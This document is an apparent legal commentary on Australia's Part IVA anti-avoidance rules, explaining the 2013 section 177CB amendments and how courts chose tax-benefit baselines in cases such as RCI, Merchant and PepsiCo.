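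The results for the taxpayer are what the scheme left the taxpayer with, ignoring tax. In the government's example, a company agrees to sell its factory for $500,000 but transfers it through its selling agent in a way that avoids tax on the gain. The company ends up with $475,000 and the agent with $25,000. A reasonable alternative is a direct sale to the same buyer for $500,000 and a fee to the agent.

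Only the taxpayer's own results count. In *AXA*, the Full Court had given weight to the fees that Macquarie Bank, another participant, would have lost in a direct sale. The government cited that reasoning as something the amendment should prevent. It also accepted that non-financial results count, such as effects on family relationships or compliance with directors' duties, and that a court may consider matters beyond the two that paragraph (a) names.

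This changes the result for the owner who sold her asset in stages. Her scheme left her with a completed sale and the buyer's money. Keeping the asset would have given her neither, and selling 40 per cent would have given her less than half the money. A plain sale of the whole asset is closest to the scheme's outcome, so her tax benefit is probably 100 even if she can prove that she would never have made that sale.

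Paragraph (b) closes off more than the argument from *RCI*. It covers everyone's tax position, including that of people who took no part in the scheme, so the owner could not argue that no one would have bought in a plain sale because the buyer's tax would have been too high. It also covers tax as a reason for choosing one route over another. In *Peabody*, the Commissioner's baseline failed because a trustee could not claim a rebate available to a company. A court could no longer reject the baseline for that reason.

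Mrs Peabody might still win today. In the speech *Mission Accomplished?*, Justice Logan (2012) of the Federal Court, who had been one of her barristers at the trial, recalled other reasons for buying the shares through a separate company: it made bank finance cheaper and kept the price secret before the public sale. These are not tax results, so they still count when a court chooses the baseline and again when it considers purpose.

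The taxes that a court must disregard are limited too. In the memorandum, the government listed stamp duty and payroll tax among the costs that a court should consider, because they do not arise under the income tax law. Parliament later added subsection (5), which extends the instruction to disregard tax to foreign tax law, but only for two provisions aimed at large multinationals, one of which is the diverted profits tax. This implies that foreign tax may still count as a commercial cost in an ordinary Part IVA case.

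The government also used the memorandum to address schemes that form one step of a larger deal. If the step has only tax results and the larger deal works without it, there is no reason to redesign the deal. If the step helps the deal to happen, a court may redesign the deal as far as necessary, but the new version must produce the same non-tax results. The government contrasted this with *Futuris*, where the company's expert had redesigned the whole float years after the event. Section 177CB does not include any of these points about larger deals. A court can use the memorandum to help interpret the section, but a taxpayer could argue that the section's words do not support these points.

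### Putting purpose first

Before 2013, section 177D put the tax benefit first and purpose second, so taxpayers who won on the baseline, like RCI and Futuris, did not also need to win on the question of purpose. The government thought purpose should come first, because it separates avoidance from ordinary business.

Section 177D now opens with the purpose test in subsection (1), followed by the eight matters in subsection (2), which are unchanged in substance. Subsection (3) adds that, despite subsection (1), the Part applies only if the taxpayer obtained a tax benefit. Parliament also reworded section 177F so that the Commissioner's power starts from a scheme "to which this Part applies" rather than from a benefit.

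The new order mainly changes the emphasis. The tax benefit remains a condition, so a taxpayer who shows there was none still wins. A court also needs a baseline to finish the purpose test, because the purpose must be to obtain a tax benefit, and section 177C defines a benefit by comparison. The government accepted this when it described purpose and benefit as two components of one inquiry. It also noted that alternatives help to prove purpose, because if the taxpayer could have achieved the same commercial result more simply, the extra complexity needs explaining.

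Not all judges have adopted the new order. In *Hilton*, a September 2026 Federal Court of Australia decision under the amended law, Justice Younan considered the scheme first, then the tax benefit, then purpose. The reordering probably accounts for little of the reform's effect, and section 177CB is the more important change.

### RCI under the new text

The James Hardie group's 1998 transactions are a good test of the amendments, although the amendments do not apply to them. RCI argued that nobody would have made the share transfer at a tax cost of A$188 million and, separately, that the group had good commercial reasons for the earlier dividend.

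Section 177CB(4)(b) bars the argument about tax cost. The government wrote in the Explanatory Memorandum that a court should not reject a baseline because the tax would have led the parties to abandon or postpone the deal, and it cited the paragraphs of *RCI* in which the court had done so. The only remaining costs of the reorganisation are the ordinary ones, about A$35 million, which the board had already agreed to pay. The condition for a taxed baseline has changed as follows:

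| | The taxed baseline is plausible if |
|---|---|
| Before 2013 | value of the transaction > tax + other costs |
| Under section 177CB | value of the transaction > other costs |

A larger tax saving therefore no longer weakens the Commissioner's case. The benefit would equal the gain the dividend removed, whether that gain was A$10 million or A$478 million.

Some of the evidence would also point the other way. The Federal Court of Australia had relied on the chairman's comments about costs in his October 1998 address to shareholders. He also told them that doing nothing was "not an option the Board could sensibly or responsibly contemplate". In 2011 that remark did not help the Commissioner much, because the chairman was not contemplating a tax bill of A$188 million. With the tax left out, the remark is good evidence that the group would have reorganised. By the time of the address, the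 board also wanted to refinance the group's debt more cheaply, which required the internal reorganisation even if the New York listing failed.

RCI could still argue that the dividend had commercial reasons, because that argument concerns purpose. Despite the tax benefit of A$478 million, RCI would win today if the court took the Full Court's view of the group's purpose, but lose if it took Justice Stone's. When the court considered purpose, RCI's claim about the tax cost could count against it as evidence of how much the saving mattered.

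A court would still have to decide whether the Commissioner's baseline was a reasonable alternative. The dividend gave RCI a claim for US$298 million against its Australian parent and left the American company owing the parent a similar sum. The Commissioner's baseline left out most of the dividend and so contained neither debt, and RCI could argue that it did not reproduce what the scheme had achieved. The Commissioner might reply that debts between companies with the same owner change little in substance, and that the main purpose of these debts was to use up Australian tax losses, a result the court must ignore. But the interest was also deductible in America, and if foreign tax counts in an ordinary case, that saving was a real result.

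The Commissioner could address the difficulty by using a different baseline. In 1996 the group's treasurer had listed three ways to bring money back from America: redeeming capital, paying a dividend, or having the American companies buy assets from the Australian ones at full value. A purchase at full value could have created the debt without reducing the value of the American shares. The treasurer rejected one version of this purchase, a sale and leaseback, because it would only have changed the timing of tax deductions and made the group more complex. Under the 2013 amendments, a court would have to ignore the timing of the Australian deductions but could consider the complexity.

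Under the annihilation approach, if the scheme is only the dividend, deleting it leaves the share transfer in place, because the transfer really happened. The Commissioner would not need to prove that RCI would have made the transfer without the dividend. But deletion would also leave the American company repaying a promissory note it had issued to fund the dividend, and receiving US$50 million of new capital it needed largely because of the dividend. A court would have to decide whether it could sensibly apply the tax law to what remained.

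### Whether the law needed changing

Justice Logan gave his speech in September 2012, between the announcement and the first draft. He had sat on the Full Court in both *RCI* and *Futuris*, and he told his audience he would follow the rule that judges do not comment on their own decisions, so he drew on other cases.

Logan began with a car dealer who in 1949 sold shares carrying rights to a special dividend, worth $22.8 million in today's money. The buyer was a company that could offset the dividend with losses. Logan thought it obvious that Part IVA would defeat such a plan, and he argued that no final decision of the High Court or the Federal Court suggested otherwise. He suggested that when the Commissioner lost, the problem might be the choice of cases, because an official whose only job is tax may mistake a tax purpose for the dominant one. His examples were *Peabody* and *Eastern Nitrogen*,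 and he had been a barrister for the taxpayer in both. *Eastern Nitrogen* concerned a company that sold its ammonia plant to a financier and leased it back.

These examples support his point about case selection, but they do not answer the government's main complaint. On Logan's account, the Commissioner lost both cases mainly because the dominant purpose was commercial. The government was concerned about taxpayers who won on the baseline, whatever their purpose. Futuris had won even though the trial judge was against it on the question of purpose. Better case selection would not have prevented that kind of loss unless the Commissioner stopped bringing such cases altogether.

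Logan's more relevant argument is that Australian company directors would breach their statutory duty of care if they ignored the tax consequences of a proposal. He also quoted an American judge whose words the High Court had approved in *Spotless*: "a tax dollar is just as real as one derived from any other source". If that is right, section 177CB(4) requires a court to compare a real board with an imaginary one that ignores one of its largest costs. Logan said that ruling out "do nothing" would be a major change and a matter for Parliament, and he warned that some companies might respond by not investing in Australia.

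The Tax Institute (2013), a professional body for tax advisers, made the same objection in more detail in its submission on the bill, calling the amendments "an unnecessary overreaction". It argued that taxpayers legitimately compare their options after tax, so a baseline that ignores tax may describe something they would never have done. In that case, the resulting figure would overstate the lost tax revenue. The Institute also thought the facts of *RCI* were too unusual for many other taxpayers to copy, and it wanted to see how the government had estimated that the changes would prevent the loss of over $1 billion a year.

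One of the Institute's arguments was weak. The Institute claimed that a taxpayer could not rely on "do nothing" if the Commissioner put forward another reasonable baseline. That is close to the gateway reading, which the Full Court had rejected in *RCI* itself.

The government replied that tax cannot be allowed to count, because counting it would let the ordinary tax on what a taxpayer has done "function as a shield" against Part IVA. A company could arrange a sale so that no tax arose, then argue, perhaps truthfully, that it would not have sold if it had to pay the tax. As *RCI* had shown, that defence gets stronger as the tax gets larger.

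The Institute wanted the tax benefit to measure the revenue lost, which is nothing if a company would never have sold at full tax. The government wanted it to measure the taxpayer's advantage over someone who did the same thing in a straightforward way. The government's measure fits better with a rule against avoidance, because the company in the example did sell, and kept the proceeds. But it leaves the purpose test as nearly the only protection for ordinary business, and in *RCI* two courts had disagreed about purpose on the same evidence.

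The reply also does not justify everything in subsection (4). It explains why tax should not count as a reason for abandoning a deal, but it is less persuasive when there are two plain ways of doing the deal, one adding 100 to the taxpayer's income and the other 60. Almost anyone would choose the second, and few people would call that avoidance, but a court cannot reject the first because of its tax. The Institute also gave the example of a baseline in which the same economic gain is taxed twice, roughly the position in *Futuris*. It said that a narrower rule could rule out "do nothing" without these results.

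The Institute proposed a further subsection requiring a baseline to be reasonable even after the court had disregarded tax. It predicted that a court applying this test would not reject a baseline solely because of its tax cost where the taxpayer's conduct was blatant or artificial. But this would have brought tax back into the choice of baseline and left judges to decide how much tax should matter, which was the uncertainty the government was trying to remove. The Institute also asked for a limit on the annihilation approach. The government had said that courts would typically use that approach where a scheme had no material results apart from tax, but nothing in the bill confined it to such cases.

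Opposition members of the House of Representatives economics committee shared some of these concerns. According to Nielson (2013), a briefing on the bill for members of Parliament, the opposition members thought the bill might be an over-reaction and might give the Commissioner unintended powers. They also objected to the start date, because the draft published in November 2012 differed significantly from the bill. The committee had received 16 submissions and held no public hearings. Its majority recommended that Parliament pass the bill, and Parliament enacted section 177CB without either of the changes the Institute had proposed. A taxpayer who thinks the Commissioner's alternative is commercially absurd must now give a reason other than income tax for rejecting it.

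## Deleting the scheme and leaving the rest

Under the annihilation approach, the Commissioner does not have to propose an alternative transaction at all. A court finds what "would have" happened by taking the scheme out of the record of actual events, in four steps:

1. Mark the boundary of the scheme, which means listing the acts and decisions that belong to it.
2. Remove everything on the list.
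3. Keep every other event that actually happened, and add nothing.
4. Apply the tax law to what remains, and compare the answer with the actual tax result.

The High Court's 2026 decision in *Merchant* concerned a baseline of this kind.

### A loss on Billabong shares

Gordon Merchant co-founded the surfwear company Billabong in 1973. Its share price fell from about 2007, and it stopped paying dividends in 2012. But Merchant expected it to recover, and his companies and trusts kept buying its shares. His family trust also owned Plantic, a start-up that was costing his group about A$1 million a month. By mid-2014 he was discussing a sale of Plantic, which would bring the trust a large capital gain.

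On 2 September 2014 the family trust sold about 10.3 million Billabong shares to Merchant's own superannuation fund. The fund paid the market price, about A$5.8 million, and the trust made a capital loss of about A$56.5 million. The talks over Plantic failed, but the trust sold it to a different buyer in April 2015 at a gain of about A$85 million. These figures come from the *Appellants' Submissions in Appeal S158/2025* (2025), which Merchant's lawyers filed in the High Court of Australia.

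The Commissioner defined the scheme as all the actions and decisions that resulted in the transfer of the shares. Removing them leaves the Billabong shares in the family trust. The fall in the share price stays, because it really happened, but a fall in price is not a capital loss for tax purposes until the owner disposes of the shares. The sale of Plantic stays too, along with its gain. For a loss, the subtraction runs the opposite way from the one for income:

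tax benefit = loss in fact − loss on the baseline = A$56.5m − 0 = A$56.5m

The taxpayers (Merchant and one of his companies) conceded at trial that there was a tax benefit on this basis, since the trust would have had no loss if it "did nothing". *Respondent's Submissions in Appeal S158/2025* (2026), filed for the Commissioner, adds that the benefit arose as soon as the trust made the loss, whether or not it later had a gain to offset.

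Nobody had to predict what Merchant would have done. The annihilation approach does not let a court add a transaction that never happened, such as a sale of the same shares to a stranger at the same price. The trust would have made the same loss on that sale, so including it in the baseline would have reduced the benefit to zero.

Deletion suits an invented loss, as it suited Sandy's deduction in the government's example, because what the taxpayer might have done instead makes no difference. But it treats a real loss the same way, and Merchant's shares really had lost most of their value. His lawyers pointed out that the definition of a scheme is so wide that, on this approach, any sale of an asset at a loss produces a tax benefit. An investor who gives up on a bad share and sells it on the stock exchange gets a tax benefit too. The benefit test therefore excludes hardly anyone with a loss,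 and the purpose test has to separate avoidance from ordinary selling.

### Why deletion usually fails for omitted income

Deleting the scheme easily gives the Commissioner a baseline without a loss, which is enough to cancel the loss. Taxing omitted income requires a baseline that contains a taxable event, which deletion cannot create. Section 260 had this weakness when applied to the owner's staged sale. Mondaq's *Hilton*, a legal commentary, reports that the Commissioner in *Hilton* had added about A$173.3 million to a company's income. The scheme involved selling the shares in a company that held the Sydney hotel. Deleting that sale would have left the hotel unsold, so the parties argued about which other transactions might have replaced the sale.

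Deletion can still work for income if the transaction that earned it lies outside the scheme. Suppose the owner signs a contract to sell her asset directly, which would add 100 to her income, and then assigns her right to the price to a related company that pays no tax, which keeps the 100 out of her income. If the scheme is only the assignment, deleting it leaves the contract, and her income is 100. If the scheme also includes the contract, deleting it leaves no sale, and the benefit falls from 100 to nothing.

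### What moving the boundary does

A wider boundary is much less of a risk to the Commissioner's case when the tax benefit is a loss. The table below applies three boundaries to *Merchant*. The Commissioner used the first for the share sale, and the other two are hypothetical. The trust actually had a loss of A$56.5 million and a gain of A$85 million.

| What the scheme includes | What deletion leaves | Loss on the baseline | Gain on the baseline |
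|---|---|---|---|
| The sale of Billabong shares to the fund | The trust keeps the shares and sells Plantic | 0 | A$85m |
| That sale and the sale of Plantic | The trust keeps both investments | 0 | 0 |
| Only the choice of the fund as buyer | A sale with no buyer | No answer | A$85m |

The tax benefit is A$56.5 million on either of the first two lines, because section 177C counts the loss by itself, without setting it against the gain. But the second line gives a strange baseline. The trust's actual gain after using the loss was A$28.5 million, leaving aside its other losses, so it would have had less to pay tax on without the scheme than with it. Drawing the boundary around the share sale avoids this problem because the gain that the loss was meant to offset stays in the baseline.

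The third line comes closest to what was unusual about the transaction. Selling shares at a loss is common, but in this sale Merchant controlled both the seller and the buyer. Deletion cannot remove the choice of buyer and keep the sale, because a court would then have to supply another buyer, which means reconstructing the transaction. Merchant's control of both sides made the sale look like avoidance, but it could not affect the tax benefit, so the parties argued about it under the purpose test.

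The Commissioner can leave an event outside the scheme, so that the court does not delete it from the baseline, and still rely on it as evidence of the taxpayer's purpose. The sale of Plantic was outside the share sale scheme, yet it counted heavily against the taxpayers. The trial judge found that they expected to sell Plantic and that the trust would not otherwise have enough losses to cover the gain. In *Hilton*, the court likewise took account of an earlier restructuring of the group when it considered purpose, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Part IVA* (2026), a law firm's note on the decision.

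### The comparison with an independent buyer

Once the taxpayers had conceded the benefit, their appeal on the share sale depended on purpose. The High Court had said in *Hart* that judging purpose involves considering the other possibilities. The taxpayers said that the ordinary way to sell shares is to an independent buyer at market price. Such a sale would have produced the same loss. The Commissioner had also accepted in the Full Court that selling to a third party to offset a likely gain does not attract Part IVA. The Commissioner's lawyers later said that this held only "in the ordinary course and without additional facts".

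The taxpayers reasoned that if both sales had the same tax result, tax could not explain why Merchant chose one over the other. In the *Appellants' Reply in Appeal S158/2025* (2026), they went through five alternatives that the parties had raised:

| Course of action | Loss on the Billabong shares | Cash for the trust | Merchant keeps control of the shares | Fund holds the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
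| Sell to the fund (what happened) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell to an independent buyer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do nothing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Withdraw cash from the fund and give it to the trust | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borrow | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sell other assets | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the actual sale has a "yes" in every column. The last three courses also had drawbacks, such as a smaller superannuation fund or more debt. The taxpayers concluded that several results together explained the sale, and that tax was not the dominant one. They contrasted their position with *Spotless* and *Hart*, where the ordinary deposit or loan would have met the same commercial aim and only the tax would have been worse.

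The Commissioner's lawyers replied that comparing the sale with one to an outsider "obscures" the detailed inquiry into purpose that the Act requires. They also argued that the comparison counted against the taxpayers. Someone who sells to an outsider gives up control of the shares and stops bearing the risk that they will fall further, whereas Merchant kept both the control and the risk. A majority of the Full Court had compared his sale to a "wash sale", in which an investor sells shares to realise a loss and immediately buys them back.

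Comparing the actual sale with a sale to an outsider helps to explain why Merchant chose the fund as the buyer. The tax result would have been the same, but he wanted to keep control. Comparing the actual sale with no sale helps to explain why the trust sold at all. Merchant already had control, and the sale added only the loss, the cash in the trust and the fund's new shareholding. The taxpayers' case therefore depended on the cash or the shareholding having mattered as a reason to sell.

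The courts below had found that neither did. The trust had no objective need for the A$5.8 million. The shares replaced 74.4 per cent of the fund's cash assets. They paid no dividends and were unlikely to start. The fund had been paying Merchant about A$500,000 a year tax-free, and after the purchase it could no longer pay his pension.

The taxpayers reasonably asked why the trust should have to prove a need for cash when the Commissioner conceded that someone who sells to an outsider does not. But someone who sells to an outsider also gets rid of an investment that has gone wrong, which is a good commercial reason to sell whether or not they need cash. Merchant wanted to keep the investment, so his explanation had to rely more on the need for cash. The taxpayers also said that the shares might recover inside the lightly taxed fund. The Commissioner's lawyers called this speculative because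 there was no evidence that the shares were undervalued.

The argument from the full row of "yes" answers would apply to most transactions, because most have some combination of effects that no alternative would exactly reproduce. A well-advised taxpayer could also add a minor effect on purpose. The Commissioner's lawyers argued that a tax purpose can be dominant even where the scheme was the only way to achieve all of its commercial results, which follows from the meaning of "dominant".

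The taxpayers' stronger objection was that, if they lost, an owner who wanted to keep shares within a family group would have to sell them to a stranger or put off realising the loss until no gain was in prospect. Justice Logan, who dissented in the Full Court, thought it could be prudent to sell at a loss when one also had a gain. The majority thought that the example of a routine sale "distracts attention from what objectively occurred in this case", because Merchant would not have sold to an outsider.

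### What the High Court decided

The High Court heard the case over two days in March 2026, according to the law firm Sladen Legal's commentary, *Merchant in a post-Budget world*. The court's online case summary, *Commissioner of Taxation v. Merchant & Anor*, listed as one issue whether the Full Court had "conducted the correct counterfactual inquiry".

The taxpayers lost on the share sale in November. *Billabong co-founder loses Part IVA appeal in Merchant case* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that all seven judges agreed the sale was a "purely internal transfer of shares between entities" under Merchant's control. They upheld the Commissioner's cancellation of the loss, which the article puts at A$56.6 million.

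A seller therefore cannot escape Part IVA just by showing that a sale to an independent buyer would have produced the same loss. The judges described the sale by the feature that the Commissioner said this comparison obscured. Their description is harder to reconcile with the taxpayers' argument that moving shares between the trust and the fund had real consequences because they were separate entities under different legal and tax rules. However, the result does not show whether an outside sale is a poor guide to the purpose of an internal one or a useful guide that happened to count against Merchant.

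The parties agreed on the baseline for the tax benefit, but that did not settle the question of purpose. Both sides accepted that "do nothing" was one possibility to consider under the purpose test, but not the only one. If that possibility alone decided purpose, Part IVA would catch every sale at a loss, including the ordinary sale that the Commissioner had conceded it does not catch. The baseline shows that the trust would have had no loss but for the sale. As the taxpayers' lawyers noted, the Full Court had held in *Minerva* (2024) that such "but for" reasoning is not enough to prove a dominant purpose.

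So a taxpayer who sells at a loss within a family group must rely on evidence of other reasons for the sale. In *The practical lessons of the Merchant case for tax advisers* (2026), Santhebennur reported a lawyer's advice to record the commercial reasons for a transaction at the time, and to check that its financial results support them. Merchant's stated reasons failed that check because the trust did not need the cash and the fund gave up income to provide it.

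## Rebuilding a reasonable alternative

Where deleting a scheme would leave no taxable event, the Commissioner needs the reconstruction approach. Finding a reasonable alternative to the scheme takes four steps:

1. Describe the scheme's substance.
2. List what the scheme achieved for the taxpayer, leaving out income tax results.
3. Propose a transaction that broadly matches both the substance and the results.
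4. Apply the tax law to that transaction and compare the answer with the actual tax result.

For the owner who sold her asset in stages, these steps lead to a direct sale and a tax benefit of 100, provided that the substance of her scheme was a sale of the whole asset to one buyer. Section 177CB does not specify how much detail a description should contain, and others are equally true:

| Description of the substance | Transactions that match it | Income on the baseline |
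|---|---|---|
| She passed the asset through related companies, with tax relief at each stage, to the buyer | Only the staged sale | 0 |
| She sold the whole asset to this buyer at this price | A direct sale | 100 |
| She raised money from an asset | A direct sale, a sale of part, or a loan secured on the asset | Anything from 0 to 100 |

The description on the first line includes the tax-saving steps, so no transaction without them can match it. The description on the last line is so general that a loan, which produces no income, matches it as well as a sale does. Listing the non-tax results helps rule out the loan, because a borrower still owns the asset and owes money. But someone must decide which results are important enough to preserve.

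### The bottling agreements

In *PepsiCo*, the High Court of Australia split four to three over how to describe a scheme. Before the judgment, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the case, in *The fight about the 2013 Part IVA amendments*, the court's first opportunity to settle how those amendments work.

PepsiCo, Inc. and Stokely-Van Camp, Inc. are American companies in the same group. PepsiCo owns the Pepsi and Mountain Dew brands, and Stokely-Van Camp owns Gatorade. Under agreements made in 2009, each appointed Schweppes Australia, an unrelated company, as the exclusive bottler, seller and distributor of its drinks in Australia. Schweppes had to buy the flavour concentrate, at agreed prices, from the American company or a group member that the American company nominated. The agreements also gave Schweppes the right to use the trade marks, but did not provide for a royalty,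 which is a payment for using intellectual property such as a trade mark.

The American companies nominated an Australian subsidiary as the seller. The subsidiary bought the concentrate from a group company in Singapore and resold it to Schweppes for only slightly more. It reported profits of $290,000 on sales of about $240 million over two years, so it owed very little Australian company tax. If part of the $240 million had been a royalty paid to the American companies, they would have owed Australian withholding tax on that part.

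The Commissioner first claimed withholding tax under the ordinary rules, arguing that the concentrate price included a royalty. All seven judges rejected this claim because Schweppes had paid the subsidiary, and the American companies had derived no income from the payments. The Commissioner's fallback was the diverted profits tax.

### The diverted profits tax

Parliament added this branch of Part IVA for large multinationals in 2017. It uses the ordinary test of tax benefit, but its purpose condition is easier for the Commissioner to meet, because obtaining the benefit need only be "a principal purpose" (one of the main purposes) rather than the dominant one.

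The diverted profits tax rate is 40 per cent. In *PepsiCo*, the tax would have applied to the whole missing royalty, not just to the withholding tax on it. Using the trial judge's valuation, the minority judges in the High Court of Australia would have ordered the two companies to pay about $18.0 million over two years. That implies a royalty of about $45 million, or 19 per cent of what Schweppes paid. The withholding tax PepsiCo was said to have avoided was roughly $2.4 million, or about one per cent of the payments.

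The decision matters beyond multinationals because the test of tax benefit is shared. Mondaq's *Landmark PepsiCo decision on Australian royalty withholding and diverted profits tax*, a legal commentary, describes the majority's comments on reasonable alternatives as relevant to Part IVA in general.

### Two alternatives that changed only the wording

The Commissioner defined the scheme as entering into agreements under which Schweppes bought concentrate and used the brands but paid no royalty. The Commissioner proposed two alternatives. In one, the agreements would have stated that Schweppes's payments were for everything the PepsiCo group provided, not just concentrate. In the other, they would have stated that the payments included a royalty.

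Schweppes would have made the same drinks and paid the same total under either alternative. The Commissioner of Taxation's *Appellant's Reply* (2025), filed before the High Court hearing, argued that the only difference would be the wording of the agreements about the payments. On this view, the alternatives matched the scheme almost perfectly, because in substance Schweppes paid money and got two valuable things, and attributing all the money to one of them was a matter of form.

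PepsiCo objected that the alternatives departed from the way it had always priced its concentrate, would make the agreements harder to administer, and offered no commercial advantage to anyone. The Commissioner of Taxation replied that section 177CB does not require an alternative to be better than the scheme. If it did, a taxpayer could defeat most alternatives by showing that the parties had no commercial reason to prefer them, which would be easy when two transactions differ only in tax.

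### Why the majority found neither alternative reasonable

Justices Gordon, Edelman, Steward and Gleeson thought that the Commissioner had misread the bargain. In their view, the concentrate price paid only for concentrate, and Schweppes got the use of the brands in return for promising to build them in Australia. Schweppes was responsible for pricing, displaying and promoting the drinks in local shops, while PepsiCo ran the advertising and sponsorship to make customers want them. Higher sales by Schweppes made PepsiCo's trade marks more valuable.

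The Commissioner had not disputed that the concentrate price was fair between independent parties, which helped PepsiCo considerably. If $240 million was a fair price for the concentrate alone, nothing was left over to pay for the brands. Treating $45 million of it as a royalty would imply that the subsidiary had sold the concentrate for $195 million, well below its fair price. The majority therefore rejected the claim that the alternatives only changed the wording. They thought making part of the price a royalty would create "a fundamentally different arrangement".

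They also relied on Schweppes being independent of the PepsiCo group, so the terms came from real bargaining. Leaving out a royalty was also standard in the market. PepsiCo had sold syrup or concentrate to independent bottlers since the early 1900s, and its competitors used a similar model. The Commissioner pointed to agreements for Vietnam, Thailand and Korea in which the group did charge a royalty. The majority doubted their relevance because they covered water and juice and did not involve selling concentrate.

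The majority concluded that the only arrangement that might have had the same substance and results was the one the parties had actually made. Without a reasonable alternative, there was no baseline that included a royalty, and so no tax benefit.

### Why the minority disagreed

Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones read each agreement as a single, indivisible transaction. Schweppes would not have wanted the concentrate without the brands, and PepsiCo would not have sold it without them. The promise to pay for concentrate therefore helped induce the American companies to license the brands. That made part of the price a royalty, even though the agreements attributed all of it to concentrate. The minority thought it irrelevant that nobody had proved the price was inflated, because the issue was what the payment was for, not how the parties had arrived at the figure.

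On this reading, changing the wording would have achieved little, since the payments already included a royalty. The American companies escaped withholding tax because the agreements let them nominate another company as the seller. Justice Colvin, dissenting in the Full Court, had refined the Commissioner's second alternative, and the minority adopted that version. It kept the agreements and the prices but made PepsiCo and Stokely-Van Camp the sellers, which the agreements already allowed. Schweppes would then have paid the royalty to them, and they would have owed tax on it.

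The minority also explained how closely an alternative has to match the scheme. Looking at the scheme's substance should exclude alternatives that "conflict with or bear no resemblance to" its commercial essence, and looking at its results should exclude those that would undermine the taxpayer's important non-tax aims. PepsiCo said one of its aims was simple pricing. But the trial judge had found considerable room for variation in the pricing terms of its bottling agreements, and under Justice Colvin's alternative the price would not have changed.

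| Step | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Schweppes bought concentrate at a fair price, and promised to build the brands as part of a wider exchange that gave it the right to use them | Schweppes paid for an indivisible package of concentrate and brand rights |
| Non-tax results | PepsiCo's usual franchise business, in which bottlers pay no royalty | The same franchise business at the same price |
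| Reasonable alternative with a royalty | None | The same agreement, with the American companies as sellers |
| Diverted profits tax | 0 | About $18.0 million |

### How much the disagreement depended on the contract

The judges differed more over the agreements than over section 177CB. Justice Colvin, whose reasoning the minority followed, had accepted that PepsiCo would have lacked the necessary purpose if the price did not include a royalty. His alternative also changed only who received the royalty, so there was a tax benefit only if the price included one.

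Both readings have a weakness. The majority's depends on treating the concentrate as having its own fair price, but PepsiCo never sold this concentrate without a licence to use the brand, so a fair price for it may already reflect the brand's value. The Commissioner of Taxation also pointed out that PepsiCo charged a royalty for its water brand, Aquafina, where there was no concentrate payment that could include one. This is some evidence that PepsiCo does not usually license a brand just to have someone promote it, and the majority dealt with it briefly.

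The minority's reading makes it hard to say when a fair price for goods does not include a royalty. Many businesses sell branded goods to distributors who need permission to use the brand. If an agreement is indivisible whenever neither side would want only part of it, some of the price in many of those sales could be a royalty. The minority left the amount to valuation evidence, which can limit the tax but gives distributors little guidance in advance.

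The same dispute affected the question of purpose. The majority did not need to decide it, but they commented that the form and substance of the agreements matched, which strongly favoured PepsiCo. They also thought the withholding tax was a negligible sum for such large companies. The minority saw a mismatch between form and substance, and counted it against PepsiCo. Since substance bears on both purpose and the baseline, a mistaken description of it can distort both parts of the test, so the purpose test is not a fully independent safeguard.

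### Resemblance and likelihood

An alternative can resemble a scheme without being likely. Suppose two companies could achieve the same commercial result through a lease or a licence, but everyone in their industry uses a lease. The licence resembles the lease in every way that matters to them, but without their particular lease they would probably have signed another lease.

Before 2013, courts asked what would likely have happened without the scheme. At the High Court hearing, the Commissioner's barrister argued that the amendments had changed the question to whether an alternative was reasonable in the sense of section 177CB. Two of the three Full Court judges had still asked whether it was reasonable to think that PepsiCo would have adopted the alternative. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found the judges' approach surprising because it made an alternative's similarity to the scheme depend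 on how likely the alternative was.

The High Court of Australia did not clearly separate resemblance from prediction. The majority began with resemblance, comparing the substance of the alternatives with that of the scheme. They then relied on PepsiCo's long-standing practice to find that a different arrangement was not to be expected, and quoted the *Peabody* test of a reasonable expectation. The minority also said the new provision reflected the approach in *Peabody*. So prediction seems to have survived the amendments in some form, although a court must now ignore income tax when predicting what would have happened.

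Relying on industry practice makes it harder to ignore tax, because tax may have shaped the practice. The Commissioner's lawyers noted that American law had treated royalties differently from other income since at least 1918, and that PepsiCo had never tried to show how that law taxed them. The trial judge had said it "would not be safe to assume" that tax played no role in the pricing, and the majority agreed, when discussing purpose, that sophisticated companies take tax into account. But if a business leaves out royalties partly because of tax, and a court then treats their absence as part of the scheme's substance, tax has also influenced the baseline. This may not have mattered much for PepsiCo, whose practice was old and common among its competitors. It would matter more where an industry had adopted a practice soon after a change in tax law.

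### Meeting the onus without another baseline

The Commissioner argued that PepsiCo had to prove a reasonable alternative of its own in which it owed no withholding tax, and could not win just by defeating the two alternatives the Commissioner had proposed. The majority of the High Court of Australia agreed that defeating the Commissioner's alternatives was not enough, but held that a taxpayer did not always have to supply a replacement.

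The majority began with the wording of section 177CB, under which a finding that a tax result might reasonably be expected "must" rest on a reasonable alternative. If no reasonable alternative exists, a court cannot make that finding, so there is no tax benefit. The majority said that taxpayers would "more usually" succeed by showing what they might reasonably be expected to have done instead, but in unusual cases could do so by proving that there was no reasonable alternative to the scheme.

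The Commissioner of Taxation's lawyers had tried to answer this in advance by arguing that the word "must" helps to define a tax benefit and has nothing to do with how a taxpayer proves that there wasn't one. The distinction is fair, but it helps the Commissioner little. If the definition requires a reasonable alternative, a taxpayer can show that the definition is not met by proving that no such alternative exists. The minority did not decide the point, because they thought PepsiCo had failed to rule out Justice Colvin's alternative.

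A taxpayer who takes this route has to prove that no reasonable alternative would have produced the tax. The owner could not do this by showing that her particular buyer would have refused a direct sale, since another buyer might have paid the same price. PepsiCo's task was easier because every alternative that would have produced the tax included a royalty in the concentrate price. Once the majority had decided that such a royalty would change the substance of the deal, PepsiCo did not have to rule out each alternative separately.

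A successful taxpayer, like RCI, is found to have no tax benefit, but for a different reason. RCI relied on the cost of the tax, which a court must now ignore, whereas PepsiCo relied on the commercial features of its agreements, which a court must consider. The ruling is most likely to help taxpayers who can present the tax-saving feature as part of the commercial bargain.

### The Tax Office's reading

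In March 2026 the Australian Taxation Office, which the Commissioner heads, published a Decision Impact Statement explaining how it will apply the court's decision. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *ATO's Decision Impact Statement on PepsiCo*, the Tax Office tried to limit the ruling on tax benefit to the facts of the case. The majority had described the facts that ruled out the alternatives as "critical" and "unique to these appeals", and the Tax Office does not expect them to apply to many other taxpayers. Corrs Chambers Westgarth doubted that this view was consistent with the majority's finding that the arrangement was market standard.

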